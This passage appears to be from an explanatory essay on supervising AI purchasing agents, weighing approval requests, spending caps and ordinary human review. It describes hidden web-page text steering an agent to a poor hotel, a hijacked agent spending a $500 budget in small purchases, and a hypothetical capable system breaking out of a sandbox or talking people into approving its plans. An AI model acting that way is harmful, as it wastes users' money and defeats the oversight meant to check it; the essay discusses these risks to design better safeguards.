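The better design cuts requests from 38 to 6 and still shows the user every large purchase. Waiting for an answer cost this user $5 and could have cost more. Someone who expects to be asleep could use AP2's autonomous mode to approve the limits in advance, but wouldn't see the hotel before paying for it.

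Under these limits, a hijacked agent could spend the whole $500 in 20 purchases of $25 without requesting approval. A separate $40 cap on total small purchases would prevent this and still leave room for the seat and the bag.

Hidden text on a web page could also steer the agent to a poor hotel for $195, and that booking would pass every automatic check. The user could catch the problem when approving the hotel, but in Yan's experiment, people didn't make better decisions when they had fewer requests. The cap is the most dependable protection because it limits spending even if the user approves the wrong hotel.

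### Are ordinary methods of supervision enough?

Understanding AI argues that the methods people already use to supervise each other should work for agents. A company might give new employees keys to their own offices but not to everyone else's. It can restrict agents further by starting a separate copy for each task and giving that copy only the files it needs.

Companies also handle important decisions in three steps: someone writes a proposal, others review it, and the company carries it out. If a factory takes years to build, a month spent reviewing an AI's blueprint adds little delay. *Understanding AI* therefore argues that competition is unlikely to force companies to give up human review, though the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have warned that it might.

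A reader's comment below the article objects that these methods fail against a sufficiently capable system, which could break out of a sandbox or talk people into approving its plans. It could win their trust just by repeatedly producing good plans.

The objection is strongest where the supervisor can't follow what the delegate is doing. Kolt, drawing on other legal scholars, makes the related point that companies build these systems to do better than people, then rely on people to check them. A parent can judge whether a game suits a child without knowing how to program one, and a traveler can judge an itinerary without seeing the searches behind it. But a manager who can't read code has no direct way to tell whether an agent's change to a payroll system is safe.

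Ordinary supervision therefore suits tasks whose results are easy to judge and whose mistakes are easy to reverse. For other tasks, the manager needs a qualified reviewer, automatic tests and limits that don't depend on understanding the agent's work, such as a spending cap. A cap protects the user only as long as the agent can't bypass the software that enforces it.
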